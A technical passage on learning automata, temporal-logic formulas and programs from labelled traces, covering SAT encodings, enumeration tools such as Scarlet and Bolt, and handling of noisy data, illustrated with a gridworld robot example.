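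Both algorithms are greedy, meaning they never undo a merge. They run in polynomial time but don't guarantee a smallest automaton. Finding one is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm must fail to do so on some samples. If a greedy learner returns an automaton with seven states, that isn't evidence that six would have been too few.

### Specification mining in software

Software engineers took up automaton learning to recover the rules programs follow when using a library, such as opening a file before reading it. Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodik and James Larus named this work in *Mining Specifications* (2002). Their tool recorded the calls running programs made to an interface, such as the X11 windowing system, and summarised the frequent patterns as a state machine.

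Nobody had labelled these recordings. The researchers assumed that a working program is mostly correct, so they learned an automaton with probabilities on its transitions and removed the rare transitions as likely mistakes. Programmers could inspect the resulting automaton or give it to a verification tool, and some of the departures from it were serious bugs.

This approach uses frequency instead of labels, so it can discard behaviour that is rare but legitimate. In the gridworld, wind seldom blows the robot into the water, so a tool that discards rare transitions could discard the drying rule along with the errors.

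### Turning the problem into a formula

A learner can be certain of finding the smallest automaton by using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true/false values to a formula's variables makes the formula true and, if so, finds one. Heule and Verwer (2010) developed the standard translation of this problem into a formula in *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers*.

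They built on an observation that François Coste and Jacques Nicolas made in 1997. A consistent automaton with n states assigns each node of the prefix tree to one of its states. If we draw an edge between each pair of nodes that cannot merge, this assignment is a colouring of the graph, with the automaton's states as the colours. In the example, 8 of the 15 pairs have an edge. Nodes 0, 1 and 2 all have edges to one another, so they need three different states.

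Ordinary graph colouring leaves out one requirement. If nodes 0 and 3 share a state, then nodes 2 and 5 must share one too, because yellow leads to each of them from that state. Heule and Verwer express this with extra variables for the transitions. Their formula has three kinds of variable:

- x(v, i) is true if node v belongs to state i;
- y(a, i, j) is true if colour a leads from state i to state j;
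- z(i) is true if state i accepts.

Four kinds of clause then describe a consistent automaton:

- for each node v, x(v, 1) ∨ … ∨ x(v, n), so every node belongs to some state;
- x(v, i) → z(i) for each positive node, and x(v, i) → ¬z(i) for each negative one;
- x(p, i) ∧ x(v, j) → y(a, i, j), where p is the node before v and a is the colour between them;
- ¬y(a, i, j) ∨ ¬y(a, i, h) for any two different states j and h, so each colour leads from a state to at most one other.

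For the five traces and n = 2, this gives 26 variables and 42 clauses. Suppose the solver puts node 0 in state 1. Node 0 is negative, so z(1) is false. Node 2 is positive, so it must be in state 2, and z(2) is true. The negative nodes 1 and 4 must then be in state 1. Yellow leads from node 0 to node 2, so the third kind of clause makes y(yellow, 1, 2) true. Yellow also leads from node 1 to node 4, so y(yellow, 1, 1) must be true as well, but the fourth kind of clause forbids both. Starting with node 0 in state 2 fails in the same way, so no two-state automaton exists. With n = 3 there are 48 variables and 93 clauses, and the solver finds an assignment from which the learner can read off the automaton.

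Modern solvers save time on larger problems by tracing each contradiction to the earlier choices that caused it and adding a clause that forbids that combination. If three choices conflict, for example, the clause rules out every automaton that contains all three, whatever its other transitions are.

The transition variables also keep the formula small. Without them, enforcing the requirement about shared states means comparing every pair of nodes reached from the same colour, which takes on the order of n²|V|² clauses for a tree with |V| nodes. With them, it takes about n²|V|. For 15 states and 10,000 nodes, the count falls from about 20 billion clauses to about 2 million.

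To find the minimum, the learner starts with a small n and raises it until the formula becomes satisfiable. The last failure proves that no smaller automaton fits. A good starting value is the size of a clique, a set of nodes that all have edges to one another. Finding the largest clique is hard, but a quick greedy search often finds a large one. In the example, nodes 0, 1 and 2 form a clique, so the search can begin at three states.

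In *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, Heule and Verwer tested an early version on a standard collection of automata with up to 21 states, concentrating on those with 16 or more. It solved each problem within about five minutes. A specialised search built around EDSM was faster on average, but the SAT solver did better on the hardest problems.

### Removing renamed copies

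Each renamed copy of an automaton gives the solver another assignment to check. This slows the search especially when no n-state automaton exists, because the solver may have to refute the same possibility under all n! namings, which is 3.6 million for ten states. Heule and Verwer reduce the repetition by fixing the states of the clique's nodes in advance. If the clique has k nodes, (n − k)! namings remain.

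*Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) removes the rest by adding clauses that allow only one numbering of each automaton's states, the order in which a breadth-first search reaches them. The start state is number 1. The search follows its transitions in alphabetical order of their symbols and gives each new state the next number, then does the same from state 2, and so on.

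For the drying rule, dry is state 1. Blue leads to wet, which becomes state 2. Brown leads back to dry, red leads to failed (state 3), and yellow leads to done (state 4). The other five ways to number this machine's states break the numbering rule.

Ulyantsev and colleagues write this as clauses by defining the parent of a state as the lowest-numbered state with a transition to it. Each state after the first must have a lower-numbered parent, which also excludes unreachable states. As state numbers increase, the parents' numbers must never decrease. If two consecutive states have the same parent, the one reached by the alphabetically earlier symbol comes first. The number of extra clauses depends only on the numbers of states and symbols, so a longer recording adds none.

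In experiments on random two-symbol automata, with 50 strings per state, breadth-first numbering cut the mean solving time for 13-state automata to 196 seconds, from 1,146 seconds with the clique method. With 14 or more states, the clique method solved fewer than half of the problems within an hour. Breadth-first numbering still solved at least half of them at 20 states, with a mean time of 903 seconds.

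Several different automata can tie for the smallest size, even when renamed copies are not counted. When Ulyantsev and colleagues gave their solver 5 strings per state, 99 of 100 problems with ten-state targets had more than one smallest automaton. With 25 strings per state, 12 did. In the gridworld example, 34,992 of the 4.25 million three-state tables fit the five labels, mostly because the labels leave many transitions unused. If every unused transition becomes a loop back to the state it starts from, four different automata remain.

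A learner can break such ties by preferring transitions that loop back to the same state, which also makes the description shorter. The tool *dfa-identify* has this option, according to its PyPI page. For the five traces, two automata tie for the most loops. Brown dries a wet robot in one and completes the task on its own in the other. Marking "blue, brown" as negative would rule out the second.

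### How large an automaton can exact solvers find?

Many prefix trees contain the same subtree several times, and removing the repetition makes the formula smaller. *DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) does this by joining two nodes if they have exactly the same labelled continuations and either share a label or both have none. In the gridworld example, it joins nodes 2 and 5, leaving five nodes. On one sample from the study of infinite games, it reduced a tree of 20.7 million nodes to 2,533. Unlike the merges in RPNI, these are not guesses, because the compressed tree represents exactly the same labels.

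Dell'Erba and colleagues compared DFAMiner with two earlier SAT-based tools on random two-symbol automata. They used 100 problems for each size, 50 strings per state and a limit of 20 minutes per problem. The table gives the mean time and the share of problems solved, using the faster of DFAMiner's two variants at most of the larger sizes:

| States | DFA-Inductor | DFA-Identify | DFAMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
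| 8 | 4 s, 100% | 10 s, 100% | 1 s, 100% |
| 10 | 51 s, 100% | 45 s, 100% | 18 s, 100% |
| 12 | 400 s, 96% | 374 s, 99% | 144 s, 100% |
| 13 | 850 s, 74% | 786 s, 82% | 390 s, 99% |
| 14 | 1,126 s, 19% | 1,100 s, 23% | 810 s, 76% |
| 15 | 1,183 s, 6% | 1,198 s, 1% | 1,060 s, 37% |
| 16 | 1,188 s, 1% | 1,185 s, 3% | 1,168 s, 4% |

Between 10 and 13 states, each extra state nearly triples DFAMiner's running time. A tool that is three times faster than the others can therefore find automata only about one state larger in the same time. For automata as small as the drying rule, all of these tools finish in a fraction of a second.

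These limits are lower than those from 2016, even though DFA-Inductor comes from Ulyantsev's group and the problems have the same nominal size. The two studies used different random samples, solvers and computers, and may have counted unfinished runs differently. The exact cut-off therefore depends on the setup, but in both studies it fell in the teens or low twenties for random automata with two symbols.

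Allowing for wrong labels sharply reduces the size of automaton the solver can handle. Ulyantsev and colleagues let the solver flip a small share of the labels and had it prove that no automaton of a given size fits the data. When it could flip 1 per cent of the labels, the proof took 12 seconds for five states, 110 seconds for six and 995 seconds for seven. At 2 per cent, the solver failed to finish most of the seven-state problems within half an hour.

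For larger automata, learners combine the two approaches. The biggest problems need hundreds of states and more than 100 million clauses, which *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) describes as too many for a SAT solver. Heule and Verwer's program DFASAT therefore merges states greedily until the remaining problem is small enough, then solves the rest exactly. It repeats this with some randomness in the merges and combines the resulting automata by voting. DFASAT won the StaMinA competition, with 95 per cent accuracy on the hardest problems, compared with EDSM's 52 per cent. The exact step only finds the smallest automaton compatible with the greedy merges, so an early mistake can still make the final automaton too large.

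Researchers are still developing these hybrids and the merging algorithms behind them. Chirov (2025) tested two ways of running EDSM before a SAT solver, one of which uses binary search to find the number of states. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) adds a general merging procedure to a software library and lets users supply their own rules for allowing and scoring merges. A greedy merge cannot be undone, so *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) presents a method that processes traces as they arrive and can correct earlier mistakes. The exact method in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* performed poorly in experiments, but a heuristic from the same paper showed promise as a preparatory step for another solver.

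### Several small automata instead of one

Many tasks consist of separate requirements, and a single automaton has to track every combination of their states. Two requirements with three states each may need an automaton with nine. There are about 10³⁷ nine-state tables over four symbols, but only about 2 × 10¹³ pairs of three-state tables.

*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) searches directly for several DFAs whose conjunction is consistent with the examples. Every automaton must accept each positive example, but only one has to reject a given negative example. In the SAT formula, each automaton gets its own copy of the variables, and the clause for a negative example changes to require that at least one automaton rejects it.

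A pair of two-state automata can explain the five gridworld traces. One checks whether the robot has touched yellow, and the other checks whether it is currently dry. The first rejects the empty trace and "blue", and the second rejects "blue, yellow". Both accept the two positive examples.

This pair has sizes (2, 2). Pairing the earlier three-state automaton with a one-state automaton that accepts everything gives another solution, with sizes (1, 3). Neither solution is smaller in both components, so there is no unique minimum. Lauffer and colleagues therefore return the whole Pareto front, the set of size combinations that no other solution improves on. Their search starts with the smallest sizes and increases them one at a time, calling the SAT solver for each combination. It skips any combination that is at least as large in every component as a solution already found.

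Lauffer and colleagues measured how long their method took on tasks in which several pairs of events each had to happen in the right order. With ten examples and a limit of ten minutes, it could find up to 11 automata when each ordering task used two symbols, and up to 8 when each used four. For two automata and four symbols, it could handle up to 190 examples. Learning a single DFA was faster, as expected, because it requires no search over combinations of sizes. But on a plot of the two times for each problem, most points lay fairly close to the line of equal times.

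The decomposition also gave a better answer on the gridworld. Lauffer and colleagues used their learner inside the 2021 demonstration-driven search, which supplies it with labelled examples. The learner found three small automata whose conjunction was exactly the intended task, whereas the single DFA from the original experiment allowed a sequence of tiles that the task forbids. The total running time was similar, because identifying automata from fewer than 60 examples was only a small part of the work. The comparison covers only one task, from the 2021 paper, and that task is a conjunction, so the advantage may not carry over to tasks that are harder to split.

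### Probabilistic automata from unlabelled demonstrations

Without negative examples, no merge ever conflicts, so the learner can collapse the whole tree into one state that accepts everything. Keeping states apart requires some other criterion. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) assume that a task consists of sub-goals and that the robot only has to track which ones it has completed, which gives the learner such a criterion.

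The method first finds sub-goals by using a clustering algorithm to identify situations that occur often in the demonstrations, such as a particular block resting in a particular place. The number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance. The method then discards clusters that overlap with the starting situations. Each demonstration becomes a sequence of sub-goals, in which each appears at most once.

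The automaton has one state for every set of completed sub-goals that occurs in these sequences. If one person completes A before B and another completes B before A, both reach the state {A, B}. The automaton can therefore combine parts of different demonstrations. If it is built from the sequences A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C, it also accepts A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The probability of each transition is its share of the recorded departures from the state it leaves. A robot follows the most probable transition, or another valid transition if a block is missing.

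Baert and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that stacked blocks. From nine demonstrations of a task with two stacks, they obtained an automaton with six valid orders. The time to build the automaton was proportional to the number of demonstrations and, in tests with up to 12 sub-goals, grew linearly with the number of sub-goals. The running time of the clustering, however, grew exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

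They also report that a SAT-based learner timed out on tasks with more than three sub-goals. This comparison is hard to interpret because they mention no negative examples, without which the smallest consistent automaton has a single state. Their own method is fast because the sub-goals and their recorded orders determine every state and transition, so it does not need to search.

The assumption that makes this method fast also prevents it from representing the drying rule. A robot that touches brown and then blue is wet, while one that touches blue and then brown is dry, but both reach the same state because they have completed the same set, {blue, brown}. The method also makes the last state of every demonstration accepting. If the wind blew a robot into lava and the recording ended there, the learned automaton would accept that ending as a success.

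## How are temporal-logic formulas searched for?

A SAT solver can search for a formula much as it searches for an automaton. Neider and Gavran developed an encoding for this in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), and many later tools build on it. They believe their method was the first to learn unrestricted LTL formulas without templates from the user. Like the automaton learners, it needs labelled traces.

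### Encoding a formula for a SAT solver

Suppose the teacher has labelled two gridworld traces. "Blue, brown, yellow" is positive and "blue, yellow" is negative. The learner fixes a number n and asks whether any formula with n distinct subformulas separates them. (By this measure the full gridworld formula has size 13 instead of 14, because "yellow" occurs in it twice.) It numbers the subformulas from 1 to n so that each one comes after its parts, which makes number n the whole formula. The SAT formula then has these variables:

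- x(i, a) is true if node i carries the label a, which is a colour or an operator;
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right child of node i;
- y(i, t) is true if the subformula at node i holds at step t. Each trace has its own set of these.

Some of the clauses make sure that the labels and children describe a proper formula. Each node has exactly one label, its children have lower numbers, and node 1 is a colour. Other clauses give the labels their meaning:

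- if node i is "brown", y(i, t) is true at exactly the brown steps;
- if node i is ¬ with child j, y(i, t) is the opposite of y(j, t);
- if node i is X with child j, y(i, t) equals y(j, t + 1), and is false at the last step;
- if node i is F with child j, y(i, t) is true if y(j, t) or any later y(j, t′) is true.

Finally, y(n, 1) must be true on every positive trace and false on every negative one.

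With n = 1, the formula is a single colour. Both traces start with blue, so y(1, 1) has the same value on both, and the solver reports a contradiction. With n = 2, the solver can label node 1 "brown" and node 2 F. On the first trace, node 1 is false, true, false and node 2 is true, true, false. Both nodes are false throughout the second trace. The learner reads off F brown, and the failure at n = 1 proves that no smaller formula works. X brown is equally small, and the user can obtain it by forbidding F brown and running the solver again.

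Neider and Gavran's version is for infinite traces that eventually repeat a loop, so the loop's first step follows its last. The encoding is otherwise the same.

With four colours and seven operators, the encoding needs 11n + n(n − 1) variables to describe the formula, plus n for the truth values at each step of every trace. The example with n = 2 has 34 variables. The full gridworld formula with 1,000 traces of 20 steps each would need 260,299, nearly all of them for truth values.

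The operator U makes the clauses grow faster. To check p U q at step t, the solver has to consider every step t′ from t onwards at which q might hold, along with all the steps in between. Covering every choice of t and t′ takes 10 terms for a trace of three steps, 56 for six steps and 364 for twelve. The encoding repeats these terms for every choice of a node and its two children, of which there are 650 when n = 13. Its size is therefore proportional to the number of traces, but rises with the cube of their length and the cube of n. On finite traces, the rule can be written in a shorter form: p U q holds at step t if q does, or if p holds at t and p U q holds at t + 1. This needs only a fixed number of terms per step.

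Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 samples that they generated from common LTL patterns, each with 50 to 5,000 traces. The stored part of each trace was 10 steps long. The solver often ran out of time on samples with more than about 2,000 traces.

The second algorithm, unlike the first, does not guarantee a smallest formula. It runs the solver on small random subsets of the traces, such as three positive and three negative ones, until the resulting formulas separate every positive trace from every negative one. A standard decision-tree learner then combines these formulas with "and", "or" and "not". With subsets of three, the algorithm finished all 192 samples, taking 21 seconds on average. Its formulas averaged 1.41 times the size of the smallest ones, although about 70 per cent were the same size. Often one small subset was enough for the solver to find the pattern that had generated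 the whole sample.

*What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of LTL learning, attributes the limits of the solver-based methods to their search techniques, which were not designed for LTL. Most of the later, faster tools build and test formulas directly.

### Merging formulas that agree on the traces

A learner can list formulas in order of size and test each one on the traces. This is cheap if it stores, for every formula, a row with a 1 for each step where the formula holds and a 0 for each step where it doesn't. The row of a larger formula then follows from the rows of its parts. For the two traces above, some of the rows are:

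| Formula | blue, brown, yellow | blue, yellow |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 100 | 10 |
| brown | 010 | 00 |
| yellow | 001 | 01 |
| red | 000 | 00 |
| X brown | 100 | 00 |
| F brown | 110 | 00 |
| F blue | 100 | 10 |
| G yellow | 001 | 01 |
| G red | 000 | 00 |

A formula separates the traces if its row starts with 1 on the positive trace and 0 on the negative one, as the rows for X brown and F brown do.

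F blue has the same row as blue. The two formulas mean different things, but swapping one for the other inside a larger formula never changes how that formula behaves on these traces. The learner can therefore discard F blue and keep the shorter formula without losing a smallest solution. This merging comes from program synthesis, where it is called observational equivalence.

Of the 16 formulas of size 2, nine repeat a row that the learner already has, so it keeps only seven. If the search continued to size 3, it would have covered 132 formulas but found only 14 different rows. Each row has five entries, but the two traces end in steps of the same colour, with nothing after them, so every formula gives those two steps the same value. That leaves four entries that can vary independently, so the search can never find more than 2⁴ = 16 different rows.

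The learner has to compare whole rows, even though only the first entry for each trace decides whether a formula is a solution. For example, X brown and F brown agree on both first entries, but putting another X in front of each makes the first trace's entries 000 for X X brown and 100 for X F brown.

Merging helps less as the data grow. Each new ending that occurs in the traces doubles the number of possible rows, and 100 traces of 20 steps can have 2,000 different endings. Fewer formulas then share a row, and each formula takes more memory, so enumeration stalls at around size 8 even with merging.

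### Taking patterns from the traces

One way to go further is to search only formulas of a convenient shape. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) does this with a tool called Scarlet. Scarlet builds its formulas from "directed" formulas, which describe events in a fixed order. For example, F(blue ∧ F X brown) requires a blue step with a brown step somewhere after it. A directed formula can specify either the exact gap between two events or a minimum gap.

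Scarlet takes these patterns from the traces. For each pattern, it records the steps at which an occurrence can end, then looks up which events come later. In "blue, brown, yellow", the pattern F blue ends at step 1 and brown occurs at step 2, so Scarlet extends the pattern to blue followed by brown. If no trace contains red after blue, it never builds the pattern blue followed by red. To find formulas with G, it swaps the positive and negative traces, searches the same way, and negates the result, which turns F red into G ¬red, for example.

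Scarlet then combines the patterns with "and" and "or". F yellow rejects traces that never recharge and G ¬red rejects those that touch lava, so their conjunction can separate a sample that neither separates alone. To decide which formulas to combine, Scarlet scores each one by dividing the number of traces it classifies correctly by one more than the square root of its size. A formula with 4 nodes that gets 90 traces right scores 30, and one with 9 nodes must get 120 right to match it. In each round, Scarlet combines the five best formulas with all the others. It reports the first solution it finds and keeps looking for smaller ones until it finishes or runs out of time.

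Raha and colleagues compared Scarlet with Neider and Gavran's solver-based tool and with SySLite, an enumerative tool, on 256 samples, each with 50 to 2,000 traces of 8 to 15 steps. With a limit of 15 minutes, Scarlet timed out on 13 samples, SySLite on 36 and the solver-based tool on 85. Scarlet was faster than the solver-based tool on every sample. All three tools finished on 170 samples with formulas of at most 7 nodes, and on 20 of these Scarlet's formula was larger than the others.

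The number of traces matters much less than the formula. Scarlet handled up to 50,000 traces of 10 steps when the task was to visit three regions in any order, a formula with 8 nodes. When the regions had to be visited in a fixed order, it failed with 6,000 or more traces, because it had to build one three-event pattern instead of combining three one-event patterns. Its running time grew almost linearly with the number of traces, quadratically with their length, and almost exponentially with the size of the formula.

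A timeout is less serious for Scarlet than for the other tools, because it had already found a separating formula in each of these tests. With five regions in any order, it found the original formula in 0.7 seconds on average, then spent the rest of its time searching for a smaller one.

In exchange, Scarlet's formulas can't contain U, F inside G, or G inside F. The drying rule needs either U or F inside G. It can be written as G(blue → (¬yellow U brown)), which on traces that stop at the first recharge means the same as G(blue → F brown), since any later brown step must come before the yellow one. Scarlet can still find some formula that separates a given set of traces, but it can't return either version of the rule.

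### Enumeration on a graphics processor

Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024), in *LTL learning on GPUs*, kept U and made the enumeration itself faster. A graphics processor performs thousands of simple operations at once if they all follow the same steps. Rows of truth values suit it well. If the learner stores the row for one trace as a 64-bit integer, ¬ flips every bit and X shifts the bits one place to the left, each in a single instruction.

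F would seem to need one shift for every later step, but doubling the distance each time is much quicker. Take a trace of eight steps with yellow only at the end:

1. The row for yellow is 00000001.
2. Combining it by "or" with a copy shifted by one place gives 00000011.
3. Doing the same with a shift of two gives 00001111.
4. A shift of four gives 11111111, which is the row for F yellow.

A trace of 64 steps takes six such operations instead of 63. A similar method works for U.

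The enumerator handles at most 64 traces at a time, so the tool splits larger samples. If φ₁ accepts half of the positive traces, φ₂ accepts the other half, and both reject all the negative ones, then φ₁ ∨ φ₂ separates the whole sample. When the tool splits the negative traces instead, it joins the two formulas with ∧. It also saves memory by comparing short summaries of the rows, so it sometimes throws away a formula whose row is new.

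With either shortcut, the tool may miss the smallest formula. For example, two halves of a sample might lead to different descriptions of the same rule, and the tool would return both joined by "or". But every formula it returns separates the traces, and given enough time and memory it always finds one. Valizadeh and colleagues aimed to handle at least 1,000 times as many traces as earlier tools, without losing speed or producing much larger formulas, and report that they succeeded. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* describes their approach as perhaps the most scalable of all.

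### Combining small formulas

The gridworld formula has 14 nodes, far too many for exhaustive enumeration, but it is a conjunction of three much smaller formulas. F yellow has 2 nodes, G ¬red has 3, and the drying rule has 7, or 8 if the learner writes → with ¬ and ∨. Enumerating every formula of up to 8 nodes therefore produces all three.

The tool Bolt, by Bathie and colleagues, uses this. It enumerates formulas of the full logic up to size 8, merging equal rows, then stops adding temporal operators and only uses "and" and "or" to combine the formulas it has. Bathie and colleagues call the problem of finding the right combination Boolean set cover, because it extends the classic problem of covering a set with as few given subsets as possible. It is also NP-complete, but much easier to approximate.

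The second stage needs only the first entry for each trace, because "and" and "or" don't depend on later steps. X brown and F brown, which the learner had to keep apart before, now count as the same. In a test on 780 tasks, this reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average. Bolt also discards a formula if another one is no larger and classifies at least the same traces correctly. Checking every pair would take too long with millions of formulas, so Bolt compares each one only with a few of the best. This reduced the number by a further factor of 3.5 to 6.6, depending on how many it compared each formula with.

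A solution exists exactly when, for every pair of a positive and a negative trace, some formula in the collection accepts the positive trace and rejects the negative one. This is easy to check. To find a small solution, Bolt builds combinations in order of size and keeps the 100 of each size that classify the most traces correctly. If this fails, it splits the sample as the graphics-processor tool does.

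Bathie and colleagues assembled 15,595 tasks from all the public benchmarks they knew of and some new ones. The traces had 16, 32 or 64 steps, with 5, 20 or 100 of each label. These are the numbers of tasks that Scarlet and Bolt solved within a minute:

| Tasks | Total | Scarlet | Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Nested U, such as a U (b U c) | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
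| Several events in any order | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
| One positive trace, many near-copies as negatives | 500 | 3 | 304 |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70 per cent of the tasks, and its formula was no larger in 98 per cent. Scarlet did better on tasks with events in any order, which its patterns fit best. According to Bathie and colleagues, Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas with more than 15 nodes. Valizadeh and colleagues put the limit at 10.

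The graphics-processor tool can't handle traces of 64 steps or more. On the 11,038 tasks with shorter traces, it solved 10,948, while Bolt solved 10,259 on an ordinary processor. Both took about 2.5 seconds on average. Bolt is faster on easy tasks because the other tool needs about 0.75 seconds to start.

Bolt doesn't guarantee a smallest formula either. Its formulas were on average 1 per cent larger than the shortest found by any of the three tools, and the true minimum may be smaller still. Without the second stage, Bolt always returns a smallest formula if it finishes, but it finishes less often. The method also depends on the target splitting into small parts. A rule with G around a body of 20 nodes doesn't split this way, so Bolt can only look for another combination that happens to fit the traces.

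### Wrong labels

If a teacher mislabels even one trace, an exact learner has to fit the mistake, usually with a larger formula. The usual remedy is to let the learner misclassify a fixed fraction of the traces.

Jean-Raphaël Gaglione and colleagues adapted the SAT encoding to this problem in 2022 by using a MaxSAT solver. Such a solver looks for an assignment that satisfies every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses. The clauses that describe the formula and its truth values stay hard, and only those that tie the whole formula to each trace's label become soft.

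This barely changes the size of the encoding, but it makes contradictions harder to find. With 100 traces and up to five wrong labels, there are about 79 million sets of labels that the solver could ignore. To rule out a formula size, it must show that no formula of that size fits the remaining labels, whichever set it ignores. The automaton learners in the previous section slowed down sharply for the same reason.

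Enumeration avoids this difficulty. The learner has already computed which traces each formula accepts, so it can count the mistakes and compare the total with the limit. In Scarlet, tolerating mistakes changes only the test for a solution. Raha and colleagues compared Scarlet with the MaxSAT tool on their 256 samples, allowing 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the labels to be wrong, and found Scarlet faster at all three levels.

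### Corrupted traces

A sensor fault changes the trace instead of its label. For example, the robot might cross a brown tile without recording it. Fahim and colleagues assume that each recording differs from the true trace in at most k places, where a place is one proposition at one step. The learner then has to consider every trace that differs from the recording in at most k places.

Take two propositions, a and b, and a recording with only a true at the first step and only b at the second. For k = 1, the true trace could be the recording itself or any of the four traces that result from changing one of its four values. That makes five alternatives. In general, p propositions and L steps give pL values, and the number of alternatives is

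C(pL, 0) + C(pL, 1) + … + C(pL, k),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For five propositions and twenty steps, this comes to:

| Wrong values allowed (k) | Alternatives for one recording |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 4 | 4,087,976 |

Even these limits allow only a few faults. Misreading one brown tile as blue changes two values, because brown becomes false and blue becomes true.

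Fahim and colleagues start from Neider and Gavran's encoding and treat every alternative as a separate trace with its own truth values. At k = 3, 100 recordings of this kind would produce up to 16.7 million traces, and a formula with 13 subformulas would need more than four billion variables. The amount of data therefore grows steeply, as does the number of candidate formulas.

The learner shouldn't require the formula to fit every alternative, since at most one of them is what really happened. Each alternative therefore gets a variable z, which is true if the learner selects it. A selected alternative of a positive recording must satisfy the formula, and a selected alternative of a negative recording must violate it. To stop the solver from selecting nothing, Fahim and colleagues have it minimise

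(1/|T|) · Σ (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) ⋯ (1 − z_q),

where the sum runs over the |T| recordings and z₁, …, z_q belong to the alternatives of one recording. Here true counts as 1 and false as 0. The product is 1 if the learner selects none of the alternatives and 0 if it selects at least one, so the total is the share of recordings that the formula cannot explain. This is a pseudo-Boolean optimisation problem, which means that the variables are true or false but the objective is arithmetic. The learner accepts a formula if the share stays below a set limit.

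Allowing for corruption also weakens the evidence. Under the drying rule, the recording "blue, yellow" should be negative. But at k = 1, one of its alternatives has brown as well as blue at the first step, and that alternative satisfies the rule. The recording is then compatible with the rule whichever label it carries, so it can't help the learner accept or reject the rule.

Fahim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated air-conditioning system with the rule that if a room is occupied and hot, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. They corrupted one proposition at a time and allowed the formula to fail on a quarter of the recordings. In three of four runs, the method returned G(AC → occupied), which leaves out the temperature and reverses the rule's direction. In the fourth, it returned a complicated formula that barely resembled the original. They also ran the MaxSAT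 tool with and without a requirement that the formula mention the air conditioning and occupancy. With the requirement, it also found G(AC → occupied) in one of the runs, in 0.9 seconds instead of 27.

In some of six further tests on common LTL patterns, the method kept more of the original structure than the MaxSAT tool. For "whenever x₁ holds, x₀ holds from then on", it found G(x₁ → x₀), while the MaxSAT tool with the added requirement found x₁ → G x₀, which applies only if x₁ holds at the first step. But the method reduced "eventually x₀" to "x₀ holds at the first step", and it did not recover the exact rule in any of the ten runs. The high tolerance may be partly responsible, since it allows a short formula to be chosen even if it is wrong about many of the recordings. Fahim and colleagues call the results preliminary. The corruption in each test affected only one proposition over at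 most four steps, and the slowest run still took 73 seconds.

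## What changes when the explanation is a program?

An automaton consists only of states and transitions, and an LTL formula draws on a short list of operators. A program can also contain variables, numbers, loops and branches, and each of these gives the learner more choices wherever it could extend a candidate. A small language for the gridworld robot shows how quickly the choices multiply. It has four kinds of program:

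- a move, which is up, down, left or right;
- P; Q, which runs program P and then program Q;
- if T then P else Q, where T tests for one of the four tile colours;
- repeat P until T, which checks T after each run of P.

A single move has depth 1, and each of the other constructions is one level deeper than its deepest part. With a basic actions and c tests, the number N(d) of programs of depth d or less is

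N(1) = a, and N(d) = a + (c + 1) · N(d − 1)² + c · N(d − 1).

The square arises because sequences and branches each have two parts that can vary independently. Here a and c are both 4. A yes/no variable called "wet" adds two actions (set and clear) and one test. If each move can also be 1 to 7 steps long, a rises to 30.

| Depth | Moves and colour tests | With the variable | With the variable and lengths |
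|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 252 | 5,580 |
| 3 | 50,404 | 382,290 | 187 million |
| 4 | 12.7 billion | 877 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ |

By depth 4, the variable and the lengths together have multiplied the number of programs by more than 16 million.

Suppose a map has no lava, recharge tiles all along the left edge, and a drying tile directly below each water tile. On this map, the following program obeys the drying rule:

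```
repeat
  if blue then (set wet; down)
  else if brown then (clear wet; left)
  else if wet then down
  else left
until yellow
```

It has depth 5, and the language with the variable has about 4.6 × 10²⁴ programs of that depth or less.

Many of these programs behave identically, and a learner would like to keep only one of each kind. For DFAs, an algorithm can check whether two candidates are equivalent. For a general-purpose language such as Python, a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no algorithm can do this for every pair of programs. (The small language escapes the theorem on a fixed grid, because the robot's cell, the variable and the current line of the program have only finitely many combinations.)

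Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, replace equivalence with a test. They treat two programs as the same if both give the same outputs on N randomly drawn inputs, and they stop any program that runs too long and count the result as an error. If a program of prior probability p agrees with the target on all N inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new inputs is at most

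(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

This is the earlier sample-size bound with 1/p in place of the number of candidates, which here is infinite. With 300 inputs and δ = 0.05, the bound for a program whose prior p is one in a trillion is about 10 per cent.

### Ways to shrink the search

Many learners build programs from the top down and leave holes, written ??, for the parts they have not yet chosen. Types limit what can go into a hole. The hole in "repeat left until ??" can take any of the five tests, but not a move. Partial evaluation runs the parts that are already chosen. If the recording starts with a move to the left, "down; ??" cannot match it, so the learner can discard this partial program along with all 382,290 ways of filling the hole with a program of depth 3 or less.

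Version-space algebra, which Tessa Lau, Pedro Domingos and Daniel Weld introduced in 2000, stores many surviving programs compactly by sharing their parts. Suppose a recording has five stretches and four program fragments fit each one. Then 4⁵ = 1,024 programs fit the whole recording, but the learner stores only the 20 fragments. FlashFill, the Excel feature that learns text transformations from examples, works this way. The saving depends on the fragments being independent, so that the choice for one stretch doesn't affect which fragments fit another. The recording shows which cell the robot occupied at the start of each stretch, but not the value of "wet", so the learner would need separate fragments for each value.

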